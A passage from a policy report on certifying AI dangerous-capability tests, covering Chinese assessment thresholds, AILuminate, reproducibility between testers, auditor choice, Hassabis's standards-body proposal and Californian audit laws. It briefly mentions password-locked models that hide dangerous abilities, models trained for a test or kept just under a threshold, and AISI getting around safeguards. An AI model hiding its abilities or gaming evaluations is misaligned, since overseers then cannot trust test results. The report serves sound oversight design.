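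The Department of Defense would choose qualified centres, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement follows FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud computing services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and the government then authorises it. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. A hospital or electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and an official would find it harder to favour a political ally.

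These centres' main advantage is that they don't depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But they do depend on the government, and the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would select them. They would therefore be well placed to find a faulty question or a poor harness, but less able to resist pressure from the department over a particular model. Congress could reduce that weakness by having a different body choose the assessors and receive a copy of their reports.

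The federation considers the cost of the assessment manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities, but the 20 working days that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations would take up nearly all of the 30-day period. Assessors could save time by examining the benchmark before a model arrives, then checking only how the NSA ran the benchmark and interpreted the results.

### Other countries

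Few other countries attach legal consequences to dangerous-capability scores. The UK's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand access or stop a release. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, training compute determines which AI systems are subject to special safety duties, as it does under American state laws on frontier models.

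China comes closest to setting a numerical pass mark in law. Rules from 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the public generative AI that can influence public opinion. The technical committee TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published requirements for that assessment in February 2024. They include the following checks.

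| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people judge the model's answers acceptable | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should not answer | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers ordinary questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions cover 31 types of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They therefore test safeguards and everyday behaviour, and a model with detailed knowledge of weapons could pass if it did not reveal that knowledge in its answers. Each company also compiles its own questions, so two companies with the same score may not have passed equally hard tests.

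The pair of refusal limits is still worth copying in other safeguard tests, because a company can't pass both by training its model to refuse everything, as it could under xAI's former limit on restricted questions.

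## Certification and who does the testing

Under China's rules, a company writes the questions for the test its own model must pass. Certification separates whoever writes the test from the company whose model is tested, so that buyers and regulators can rely on a result without repeating the test. It depends on a chain of organisations and documents, several of which are missing for dangerous capabilities.

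### What a certificate needs

Before a regulator can certify that a model can't give a novice much help with a cyberattack, somebody has to write a standard that specifies the tasks, the harness, the elicitation effort, the threshold and the rule for close scores. A competent tester then has to apply it.

Buyers can't easily judge a tester's competence, so an accreditation body does it for them. Bodies that accredit conventional laboratories, such as those that analyse drinking water, usually use the standard ISO/IEC 17025. They inspect staff, equipment and records, and laboratories typically also have to analyse samples whose contents the test's organisers already know. The equivalent for AI could be a model that researchers have trained to hide a dangerous ability until it receives a password. A tester who reported that this model was harmless would not be good enough at eliciting hidden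 abilities.

A certificate should cover one version of a model and one use. A certificate for a chat assistant, for example, shouldn't cover the same model once a company lets it run commands on a network.

After issuing the certificate, the certifier has to keep checking the product on sale, a process called surveillance. Short checks can reveal a serious change. Suppose a certified product gives dangerous help in response to 1% of test requests, and an update raises this to 5%. If the tester sends 100 requests a month and investigates whenever four or more get dangerous answers, one monthly check has about a 74% chance of catching the change, and two have about a 93% chance. In a month with no change, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%.

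Finally, someone needs the power to withdraw the certificate. Withdrawal can end the use of a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it is only a warning if people have already downloaded the model.

| Link | State for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Written standard | Guidance on testing and reporting, but no agreed tasks or threshold |
| Competent tester | Government institutes and a few specialist organisations |
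| Accreditation of testers | None yet; California's new rules for AI auditors come closest |
| Certificate for a version and a use | None |
| Surveillance | Some testing after release, by agreement with developers |
| Withdrawal | The European Commission can order a model off the market, but there is no certificate to withdraw |

The lack of an agreed threshold is the biggest gap. An accreditation body could confirm that a tester follows NIST's advice on prompts and transcripts, but that advice doesn't specify what score is too high.

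### AILuminate

The closest working example is AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark. It covers 12 hazards, and its early version included violent crime, child abuse and hate. In the prompts for each hazard, a user may announce a harmful plan, ask how to carry it out or whether to do it, or ask for excuses to use if caught.

Some prompts are public and others are hidden, so a gap between a model's results on the two sets can reveal that it was trained for the test. The designers explain in IEEE Spectrum that they wanted results a non-specialist could understand. They planned a single overall grade, like a film rating, then a grade for each hazard, then details of the tests with sample prompts and responses.

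The grades for each hazard are essential because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a model gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of prompts on 11 hazards and 20% on the twelfth, its overall rate would be only about 2%. A regulator worried about weapons should set a separate limit for that hazard.

Marking is expensive. A human rating often costs tens of dollars per response, and a full test might have tens of thousands of prompts. At 20 dollars each, 20,000 ratings would cost 400,000 dollars. The designers therefore use AI models to rate most responses and people to check them. But when unsafe answers are rare, even a good rating model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.5% of responses are unsafe, and that the rating model catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the safe ones. The reported rate is then

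$$0.005\times0.8+0.995\times0.01\approx1.4\%$$

and about 70% of the flags are mistakes. The model would fail a 1% limit that it actually meets. People could check the 280 or so flagged responses for about 5,600 dollars, which would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the unsafe answers that the rating model missed.

AILuminate tests how a model responds to harmful requests, not what it can do, so a weak model that lacks dangerous knowledge can get the same grade as a strong model that reliably refuses.

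A good AILuminate grade may not show that a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. The early version of the benchmark used simple, clear-cut prompts, though its designers were working on harder ones. Raconteur reports that AISI found ways around the safeguards of all 22 models in a test with 1.8 million attempts. A certificate for dangerous capabilities could still copy AILuminate's hidden prompts and layered grades.

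### Getting the same result twice

Certification also requires different testers to get similar results for the same model. National institutes don't yet have a common method. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but objected that its tests and those of its American counterpart were not standardised. A single test would save the companies money, but they are right that a certificate shouldn't depend on which institute a developer uses.

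Longer tests won't solve this problem. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard error of one tester's score, and $\sigma_L$ the spread between testers that comes from differences in their harnesses, prompts and marking. The gap between two testers' scores then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_L^2)}$$

If $\sigma_r$ is 2 percentage points and $\sigma_L$ is 4, the standard deviation is about 6.3 points. With unlimited questions, $\sigma_r$ would fall to zero, but the standard deviation would still be about 5.7 points. A model close to the threshold could therefore fail in London and pass in Washington, even if both institutes did careful work.

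To measure this spread in scores, each institute has to test the same stored model separately before it sees the others' results. A joint evaluation, such as the British and American institutes' evaluation of Kimi K3, measures the spread only if each institute also runs the test alone. The institutes can then compare transcripts to find which settings caused the differences, and specify those settings in the standard.

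### Choosing the tester

Four kinds of organisation could do the testing, and each has a different weakness.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows the model best | Weakest, since it gains from a low danger score | The company |
| Government institute | Whatever the developer allows, unless the law gives more | Can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and attacks | Needs no money from developers, but depends on politicians | Taxpayers |
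| Private auditor | Set by contract | Often strong in one field | Depends on clients for fees | Usually the company |
| Industry body | Potentially wide among its members | Can offer industry salaries | Depends on the largest companies for money | Its members |

The developer will have to run many tests anyway, because it needs results during training. An outsider should repeat the tests that affect the developer's legal duties. A government institute is the natural choice to test for biological weapons and advanced hacking capabilities, because the most realistic tests may use secret information. Private auditors are better suited to routine checks on many models.

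Companies that can choose their auditor may shop around for a favourable result. If each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, a company that hires three and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of getting a clean report. A regulator could assign the auditor, or require companies to register each test before it begins and report every result.

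Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and they would learn a lot about a competitor's unreleased product. Their findings would be useful as leads for a neutral tester to check, but not as grounds for refusing a certificate.

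### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government's testing centre relies on developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so five major developers were giving the centre early access to their models.

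Under the agreements, the centre can test models before and after release. Edwards adds that evaluators from several agencies can take part and that some tests can happen in classified facilities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This shows that government testing of frontier models is practical, but the number alone doesn't show how strict the tests were or whether they changed any company's plans.

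A developer can stop cooperating, and the centre has no permanent legal standing. It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. A certifier would need more protection from political pressure than the centre has, perhaps including a fixed term for its director.

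### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which would have to submit models for testing. AI companies would provide most of the money, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

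The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would cover hacking, biological threats and other dangers, as well as signs of deception. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a Frontier-class model would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This requirement could also cover foreign and open models.

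Benchmarks would therefore be used first to choose which models the body reviews and later to help decide which ones can go on sale. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige, which may be true while the review is voluntary. But if failing the review could keep a product off the market, a company just above the threshold would have a reason to score slightly lower. The thresholds would also change as AI improved, so a model could lose its frontier status without becoming any less dangerous.

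Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every three months and replace saturated ones. Developers would help to design the first tests, and the body would later write held-out tests. The held-out tests should be ready before passing becomes compulsory, since companies should not help to write tests that decide whether they can sell their products. The proposal leaves open who would decide that the process worked. A reasonable requirement would be that separate testers reach the same verdict on the same models, including some with hidden abilities.

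Critics disagree about how much power the tester should have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, according to Kahn, who quotes him.

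FINRA's record gives some reason for caution. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted", it applied the label to none, though SLCG Economic Consulting judged that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring claims over investments, so it isn't neutral, but FINRA depends on its members for money, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them.

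### The developers' own standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The details come from unnamed sources.

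*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body they now plan, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce its rules.

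李's fuller account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some doubted that the US testing centre had enough resources and wanted to supplement its tests. The authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round.

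Certifying auditors would fill a gap, but it is the job AI companies are least suited to control. An auditor that could lose its certification over a critical report would have a reason to soften its findings. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the planned authority would copy its structure without that oversight. An accreditation body that takes no money from AI developers would be a better choice.

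Another objection is that the large American developers are forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, an accusation that CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) attributes to Aidan Gomez, who runs their Canadian competitor Cohere. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation. A test can exclude competitors, for instance by requiring procedures that only the largest companies can afford. Giving smaller developers seats on the board would help prevent this.

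### What the audit rules require

California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law makes an audit a condition of doing business, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. A company may still want an audit because it can reduce the company's liability for harm.

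AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029, although Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors must describe their services and procedures, refer to applicable standards such as those from NIST, and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company being audited in the previous 12 months.

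Registration shows who the auditors are and how they say they work, but not whether they test AI well. SB 813 comes closer to accreditation by creating a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that it also sets criteria for choosing them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it feared separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing.

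Nothing in Mondaq's account suggests that either law prescribes a benchmark. The audits cover the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A company can pass such an audit even if its test for dangerous capabilities is poor. For example, if a company's policy requires ten attempts at each hacking task, the auditor can confirm from the records that the testers made them. But ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, so the company could follow its policy and still miss a dangerous capability.

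Illinois goes further than California by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An audit requirement does not by itself specify what the auditor must test, so its value depends heavily on the standard the auditor applies.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and fits on one page. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to four layers of control:

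- technical controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological threats;
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls and monitoring work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but until those exist, two auditors could use quite different tests. CNA reports that at the December meeting with the administration, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those minimum standards exist.

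Other governments are moving towards outside testing before they have settled on a test. Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies have signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and develop common technical standards. But the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

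In November the Australian government announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law or the thresholds that would determine which models it covers.
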